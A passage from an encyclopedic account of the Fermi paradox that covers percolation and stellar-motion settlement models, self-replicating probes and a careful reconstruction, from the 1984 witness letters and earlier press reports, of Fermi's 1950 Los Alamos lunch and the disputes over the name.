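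Drake expected civilizations to try a few such missions and then give up, as people had stopped building Concordes and cancelled the last flights to the Moon. His comparison is a strong argument against emigration as a remedy for overcrowding. It applies less to people who leave for other reasons, and Drake's own figures suggest that the energy needed might not deter them. He calculated that sunlight could support about 10²² people in the Solar System. One mission with braking would take about 8 × 10²² joules, or 8 joules per person in a population of that size, which is less than it takes to lift a kilogram by a metre. A much smaller society would find the mission a heavy burden, so the objection is strongest against early departures, but it does not show that nobody would leave over millions of years.

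### Colonies that send no ships

Jones assumed that every successful settlement eventually sends out emigrants. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis dropped that assumption in a percolation model, which treats settlement like water seeping through a porous rock with some of its channels blocked. In his model, ships have a limited range and some colonies never send any. The outcome depends on whether the share of colonies that send ships is above or below a critical value.

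Suppose each colony that sends ships founds five others. If fewer than one in five of these do the same, the number of colonies sending ships falls with each generation until the expansion ends. The share needed to sustain expansion is higher in a real region of space, because neighbouring colonies compete for the same sites. Above that share, settlement can continue indefinitely but may leave empty regions surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding. The Sun could lie in one of these regions, in which case we could infer little about the rest of the Galaxy from the absence of visitors.

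*Computer simulation of cultural drift* had earlier found a similar pattern when societies changed at random as they spread. Their territories became highly irregular, with habitable worlds left empty even near the home planet, and they expanded more slowly than simpler models predict. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015) applied Landis's model to the actual positions of the star systems within 40 pc of the Sun. It left out civilizations from farther away, so it cannot show whether empty regions would survive in the Galaxy as a whole.

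Landis's explanation requires less agreement among civilizations than Newman and Sagan's, because it allows many colonies to keep expanding. But it assumes that if a colony sends no ships, neither it nor its descendants will ever decide to. It also assumes that the stars stay in place, although they move relative to one another over millions of years.

### Moving stars and settlements that die out

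Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included the motion of the stars in their 2019 model. They also assumed that only some systems are suitable for settlement. They called this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers reach a world that seems habitable but cannot live there.

In this model, the speed of the settlement front depends on how many suitable systems are within a ship's range. Where there are many, the front moves nearly as fast as the ships, slowed by the time spent preparing each new launch. Where there are few, settlers have to wait for a suitable star to drift within range. With a range of 10 light-years and the density of stars near the Sun, this wait becomes the main limit on the front's speed when fewer than about one system in seven is suitable.

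Even then, the stars carry the settlements with them. Their typical speed of 30 kilometres per second is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ pc a year, 30 times the speed of the front in Newman and Sagan's report. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second and would spread settlements across the Galaxy in roughly 300 million years, however slow the ships were. This figure matches Jones's upper limit only by coincidence, since Jones derived his from slow emigration.

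The region behind the front would also fill up. Going from one settled system to a hundred billion takes about 36 doublings, so each doubling would have to take some 270 million years for settlement to be incomplete after 10 billion years. If every system were suitable, doubling that slowly would require ships with a range of less than 0.07 light-years. That is about a sixtieth of the distance to the Sun's nearest neighbour, and any ship that can reach another star can travel much farther.

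These estimates treat stellar motions as random and leave out the Galaxy's rotation. A later simulation by a team that included Jason Wright, one of Carroll-Nellenback's co-authors, included the stars' orbits around the galactic centre. Centauri Dreams shows how the rotation stretched the settled region into spirals. Syfy reported that even under pessimistic assumptions, the whole Galaxy could be explored in less than 300 million years.

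A Galaxy that fills up need not stay full. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let settlements die out, and in their model the share of suitable systems occupied at any time eventually becomes

occupied share = 1 − (time between launches / lifetime of a settlement)

If settlements last a million years and each takes half a million years to send a ship, half the suitable systems are empty at any moment. If settlements usually die before they can send a ship, the formula predicts that all will disappear. But in the simulations, some survived in clusters where suitable systems happened to lie close together. When one settlement died, a neighbour resettled the system. Large regions outside the clusters stayed empty.

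The Earth could lie in such a gap. In one example, where 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, a system has about a 10 per cent chance of going unsettled for at least a million years. In a simulation where a few clusters of several dozen systems survived, the chance was about 89 per cent. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose a million years partly because their simulations did not cover longer periods. They argue that settlers could have lived on the Earth in the remote past and left no trace that geologists would recognize.

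Gaps in settlement explain the absence of visitors better than a slow front does, but the explanation depends on how long traces survive. In the model by Carroll-Nellenback's team, the chance of remaining unsettled falls exponentially with time. A 10 per cent chance over one million years becomes one in ten billion over ten million. Even an 89 per cent chance becomes about 31 per cent over ten million years, and roughly one in 100,000 over a hundred million. If settlers' remains would stay detectable for a hundred million years, the gaps in these examples do not explain why nobody has found any. Erosion and moving continents destroy remains on the Earth, but Jones expected his settlers to live in orbit, where ruins might last much longer. Jones and Carroll-Nellenback's team both find that the Galaxy can fill in a small fraction of its age, so their main disagreement is about what settlers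 leave behind.

### Self-replicating probes

Short-lived settlements and a shortage of suitable worlds matter much less if machines spread instead of settlers, because a self-replicating probe would build copies of itself from local material and not need a habitable planet. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) acknowledges that in settlement models the Earth can lie in an unvisited region, but concludes that the Fermi paradox stands. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) distinguishes the gradual settlement of attractive worlds from the spread of machines, for which the Aurora effect is probably weaker.

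Kipping extended the argument from one galaxy to the whole universe. His model has only three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a self-spreading technology, how fast the technology travels, and when the first could have appeared. Each outbreak spreads as a sphere, and the expansion of the universe slows its progress from galaxy to galaxy. A technology that travels at a tenth of the speed of light and could have begun 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have reached half the universe by now if it arose about once per million galaxies. At nearly the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough. The rates differ a thousandfold because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the speed.

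Such figures make it harder to explain the absence of visitors by distance, since the technology could have come from other galaxies as well as our own. But they apply only to machines that spread without stopping, which a civilization might never build. Kipping also assumes that a transformed region no longer contains observers like us. We would then find ourselves in an untouched region even if most of the universe had been transformed, which makes it harder to infer the rate of outbreaks from our surroundings.

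Machines might also expand without attracting attention. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that autonomous industry could make expansion worthwhile even where fast biological settlement is not, and that slow growth with few detectable emissions might be the sensible course. It builds on a proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that civilizations which expand too fast collapse, while sustainable ones spread slowly or not at all. If expansion is quiet, probes could have crossed the Galaxy long ago and still be here undetected, so a short filling time would not be evidence that humanity is alone.

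## What Fermi's companions remembered

Until 1984 the story of Fermi's question circulated without a known witness. Heppenheimer (1979), in *The Fermi Paradox*, placed the remark at a dinner party in 1943, where Fermi looked around and said, "Where are they?" Asked whom he meant, he replied, "The extraterrestrials." Others placed the remark at Los Alamos during the war or shortly afterward. Jones complained that the story changed with each retelling.

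Sagan had used the question in a book with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, but Jones learned that Sagan had forgotten where he heard it. The physicist Hans Mark had not been at the lunch, but he remembered a retelling at Los Alamos in the early 1950s, which linked the remark to the laboratory. Several people suggested asking Edward Teller, the physicist best known for helping develop the hydrogen bomb, and Jones wrote to him on 13 July 1984. On 4 September he wrote to Herbert York, another weapons physicist. York replied that the fourth person at the table was Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Indiana University, and Jones wrote to Konopinski on 24 September.

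### The three replies

All three men remembered Fermi asking the question at lunch in Fuller Lodge, but they disagreed about much of the rest.

| | Teller, 13 August | York, 11 September | Konopinski, 17 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | "Where is everybody?" | "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" | "But where is everybody?" |
| Talk before it | On the walk, faster-than-light travel and perhaps flying saucers; at the table, some everyday subject | None that he remembered | On the walk, flying saucers, a cartoon and faster-than-light travel |
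| People at the table | About eight | Four | Four, he thought |
| Date | Soon after the war, probably before 1950 | Summer of 1950, 1951 or 1952, very probably 1951 | None at first; summer 1950 after Jones found the cartoon |
| What Fermi said next | Little; somebody perhaps mentioned the great distances to other living beings | Calculations, then possible reasons for the absence of visitors | Not mentioned |

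Konopinski remembered the walk to lunch best. When he joined the others, they were discussing flying saucers, which reminded him of a cartoon he had just seen in *The New Yorker*. New York's public trash cans had been disappearing, and the cartoon showed little green men carrying them to a saucer. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory, since it explained both the saucer reports and the missing cans.

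The talk then turned to whether saucers could exceed the speed of light. Teller recalled Fermi asking him how likely they were to have clear evidence within ten years of a material object moving faster than light. Teller said one in a million. Fermi thought that much too low and suggested 10 per cent, which Teller described as Fermi's well-known figure for a miracle. Konopinski did not remember these numbers, only that they changed rapidly as the two men argued.

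Fermi's question seemed to come from nowhere. Teller and York recalled that everyone at the table somehow understood he meant extraterrestrials, and Teller and Konopinski recalled laughter.

Only York remembered Fermi going on to make calculations. In his account, Fermi estimated the probability of earthlike planets, of life arising on them, and of humans arising from that life, and then the likely rise and duration of high technology. He concluded that visitors should have reached the Earth "long ago and many times over". He then suggested three possible reasons why none had come: interstellar flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough to attempt it. York warned that he was "much hazier about these last remarks" and that Jones should probably discount them. York most likely meant the three explanations and not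 the calculations, but his wording is ambiguous.

### Dating the lunch

The cartoon helped Jones date the conversation. Helen Stark, a librarian at *The New Yorker*, found it in the issue of 20 May 1950. It was drawn by Alan Dunn. In February 1985 Konopinski confirmed that it was the one he had meant, and said he was now certain the lunch took place in the summer of 1950, because the cartoon had still been fresh in his mind.

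York wrote in his letter that he was visiting Los Alamos to prepare for a nuclear test called George, which took place on 8 May 1951. If the conversation happened in summer, it was therefore no later than 1950. Fermi's surviving correspondence shows that he visited every summer in those years. The laboratory's attendance and travel records, which might have settled the date, no longer exist.

York preferred 1951, but that year conflicts with his memory of a forthcoming test. He may have remembered the purpose of the visit correctly and taken the year from the test. Or he may have been wrong about the season, since a visit in early 1951 would fit both the year and the preparations for the test. But Fermi would then have been at Los Alamos outside his usual summer stay, and the cartoon would have been most of a year old.

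Teller's date of "probably before 1950" conflicts with the cartoon if the talk on the walk and the question at lunch happened on the same day. Konopinski placed them on the same day. Teller thought so too but wrote that he was not certain, and York remembered nothing of the walk. If Teller had merged two occasions, the cartoon would date only the conversation about saucers. York's visit would still point to 1950 for the question, because he connected the visit with the lunch. Summer 1950 therefore has two lines of support, each based on one man's memory.

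### How far the accounts are independent

The three witnesses were writing 34 years after the event, and Jones had told each of them the popular version before asking for his own. His letter to Teller described a lunchtime conversation, a quick calculation by Fermi, and Fermi's announcement, "If you are right, then where is everybody?" Jones sent York the same story with a copy of Teller's reply, and sent Konopinski copies of both earlier replies. To get independent accounts, an investigator would have asked each man an open question without showing him the other letters.

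The version Jones passed on also changed between July and September. He told Teller that the conversation had turned to interstellar travel or signalling. Teller brought up faster-than-light travel and flying saucers in his reply. Jones then told York that the popular story concerned faster-than-light travel, and told Konopinski that it involved flying saucers. Teller's letter is the obvious source of these details, though Jones could have heard them from somebody else. So Konopinski's agreement with Teller about the walk is weaker confirmation than it looks. His agreement with York about the number at the table is weaker still, since he wrote that there were four "just as Herb York remembers it".

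The more valuable testimony went against the prompting. Teller was sure that Fermi had not said "If you are right", because his question was not tied to anything under discussion. York had read two versions of the question and gave a third. Konopinski described a cartoon that no earlier letter had mentioned, and it turned out to exist.

York's recollection of Fermi's calculations is harder to judge. Jones had told him that Fermi did a calculation, and by 1984 the Drake equation had made this way of reasoning familiar to anyone interested in the subject. York might have vaguely remembered Fermi estimating something and filled in the details from the equation. But Fermi calculates before asking his question in the popular story and afterward in York's letter, so York was not simply repeating what he had read. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox: The role of the L factor* (2020) says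 that nobody knows what calculations Fermi made at the lunch, if he made any.

### What Jones left out

Jones combined the letters into a single narrative for the 1985 report, which made them seem more consistent than they are. He quoted Teller's belief that the lunch took place shortly after the war but omitted his more specific "probably before 1950". He also omitted Teller's doubt about whether the faster-than-light conversation and the question fell on the same day, so the walk and the lunch read as one continuous event. The narrative also leaves out Teller's rejection of the popular wording, although the purpose of the inquiry was to correct the legend.

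Jones made smaller changes to the other accounts. York had advised discounting the explanations, but Jones wrote that York "confessed to being hazy" about them. Jones also wrote that Konopinski and York were "quite certain" that only four people were present, though Konopinski had written "I think". He did quote York's "very probably 1951" and explained why the George test suggested 1950 instead.

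The report reprints the letters in full, so a careful reader can still see the evidence. In the version he published in *Physics Today* in August 1985, Jones left out both of Teller's statements about the date, Teller's estimate of eight people, and York's preference for 1951. He kept York's preparations for the test as support for 1950. In the report, he first dated the conversation to "about 1950" and later called summer 1950 "quite probable". In the magazine, he introduced it simply as a conversation in 1950. The omissions explain why the date can seem more certain than the letters justify, though they do not make another year more likely.

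### Earlier appearances in print

All three witnesses have since died, so new evidence about the lunch has to come from documents. Martin (2018), in *The Origin of the "Fermi Paradox"*, called the history of the question now "(relatively) straightforward", unlike the history of the paradox. Newspapers and conference proceedings from the early 1960s contain versions of the story that Jones did not have, recorded long before he wrote to anyone about it.

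The earliest printed use identified in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) was a 1963 footnote by Sagan. Sagan quoted Fermi as asking "Where are they?" during the war, in what he called a "now rather well-known dinner table discussion". His phrase suggests that the story had already spread, and Garson O'Toole (2017) and Bill Mullins (2017) confirmed this in *Fermi's Question*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

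In June 1960, the Associated Press reported a lecture in which Teller asked, "If there is life out there, then where is everybody?" He did not credit Fermi in the passage quoted. O'Toole found a United Press International article from March 1961 that credited Fermi with the question "Where is everybody?" and cited a new book on space by Ralph Lapp. The article appeared two years before Sagan's footnote, and its wording is closer than Sagan's to what Teller and Konopinski remembered in 1984.

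Mullins found another recollection by Teller, from a naval symposium on missiles and rockets in Concord, California, in April 1961. Teller said that "years ago" he had taken part in an interesting discussion of the question "Where is everybody?" The question was why Martians and the inhabitants of planets around other stars had neglected the Earth. He added that perhaps "we are the only peculiar things in the universe". He did not name the other participants, but he was almost certainly referring to the lunch.

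These reports strengthen Teller's testimony, because they show that he remembered such a discussion 23 years before Jones prompted him. They also make one part of his testimony less useful as evidence about Fermi. In 1984 Teller recalled that perhaps somebody, whom he did not name, had said we live "somewhere in the sticks", far from the centre of the Galaxy. But Teller had suggested in the 1960 lecture that we might be suburbanites in a "God-forsaken outpost". The remark in the letter may have been his own at lunch, or a later thought that he had come to associate with the lunch.

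The lecture may help explain the wording that Teller rejected. He had once put an "if" and a "then" in front of the question himself, and people who heard it in that form could have attributed it to Fermi. This is only a guess, as several other people were asking much the same thing without mentioning Fermi. As examples, Mullins lists a profile of the engineer Simon Ramo and an astronomy textbook by Stuart Inglis, both from 1961, and a conference talk by the oceanographer Roger Revelle in 1962.

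By 1964 the science editor of the *Los Angeles Times* had quoted Fermi's question, and a Minneapolis newspaper had quoted Drake telling the story. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* therefore wrongly describes the question as virtually unknown until 1975. Mullins called Jones "sloppy" for crediting Sagan with its first use. Jones made that claim in his letters to Teller and York but did not repeat it in the published narrative.

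The wartime date probably comes largely from Sagan. His 1966 book with Shklovskii opens a chapter with the quotation "Where are they?", attributed to Fermi and dated 1943. O'Toole had seen only a fragment online, but Jim Parish confirmed this from his own copy. If flying saucers came up on the same day as the question, 1943 is too early, because newspapers first used the term in 1947.

### Whether the paradox is Fermi's

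Gray, who also wrote the Scientific American article on the origin of the name, used the letters Jones received to argue that "Fermi paradox" is a misnomer. Fermi never published anything on the subject. York recalled him questioning whether interstellar flight was possible or worthwhile, and Teller recalled a remark about distance. None of the three companions who wrote to Jones reported that Fermi doubted the existence of extraterrestrials or called their absence a paradox. Gray concluded that Fermi was asking whether interstellar travel was feasible. He proposed the name "Hart-Tipler argument" for the inference that extraterrestrials don't exist because none have visited.

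Gray is right about the inference, since no surviving account has Fermi concluding that extraterrestrials do not exist, and Hart set out that argument in print. But Gray's description of Fermi's own view depends on a selective quotation from York. His excerpt omits the sentence just before it, in which Fermi concludes that visitors should have come "many times over", and which conflicts with Gray's reading. The excerpt includes the three possible explanations, the part of the account York trusted least, but stops before York's advice to discount them.

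With the missing sentence restored, York's account is that Fermi expected visitors, saw that there were none, and looked for an explanation. People now call this conflict the Fermi paradox, whether or not he used the word "paradox". He considered that interstellar travel might be impossible or not worth the effort, and that civilizations might be short-lived. Teller's recollection of the walk also suggests that Fermi had not ruled out interstellar travel, since he gave, perhaps jokingly, a 10 per cent chance of evidence for faster-than-light motion within a decade.

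York's memory may be wrong, but he is the only witness who attributed doubts about interstellar travel to Fermi. Without him, Gray would be left with Teller's testimony, and in Teller's 1961 version the discussion led to the thought that humanity might be alone. Teller may have added that thought himself, but it is still a reason to doubt Gray's claim that the existence of extraterrestrials was not in question at the lunch.

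Gray also objected that there is no paradox. Hart's argument, he wrote, rests on several unproven assumptions about travel and settlement, and if any of them is false, the contradiction disappears. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that many paradoxes in physics are not strict logical contradictions either. Olbers's paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark, also disappears once one finds the false assumption. On this point, the two disagree mainly about what "paradox" should mean.

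Gray thought the name "Fermi paradox" mattered because Fermi's authority could discourage searches for extraterrestrial signals. Senator William Proxmire used a similar argument in 1981 when he ended the following year's funding for NASA's search. He cited Tipler, so the episode shows that the argument had influence, but not that Fermi's name contributed to it.

Ćirković considered the dispute about the name irrelevant to the scientific problem. Astronomers still speak of planetary nebulae, for example, although these have nothing to do with planets. He also reinterpreted the letters, arguing that because York mentioned short-lived civilizations, Fermi must have thought that longer-lived ones could travel. This reading is as selective as Gray's, because it ignores the first explanation in York's list, that interstellar flight is impossible. Ćirković's claim that the historical record is ambiguous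 is better supported.

The term "Fermi paradox" came from the legend. David Stephenson introduced it in 1977, before anyone had questioned the witnesses, and he told Gray that researchers of the time often mentioned Sagan's story about Fermi. He had put the term in quotation marks to apologize for attaching a short label to "a large and indistinct field of conjecture".

David Viewing is another candidate for the credit, along with Hart. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) names Viewing as the first person, to his knowledge, to make the paradox explicit. In 1975, the year of Hart's paper, Viewing wrote that all our logic assures us that others must exist, "And yet we do not see them." Unlike Hart, he thought that they might well exist, and he recommended looking for their probes as well as their signals. Crawford acknowledges the objections to both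 "Fermi" and "paradox", but continues to use the term because the attribution has stuck.
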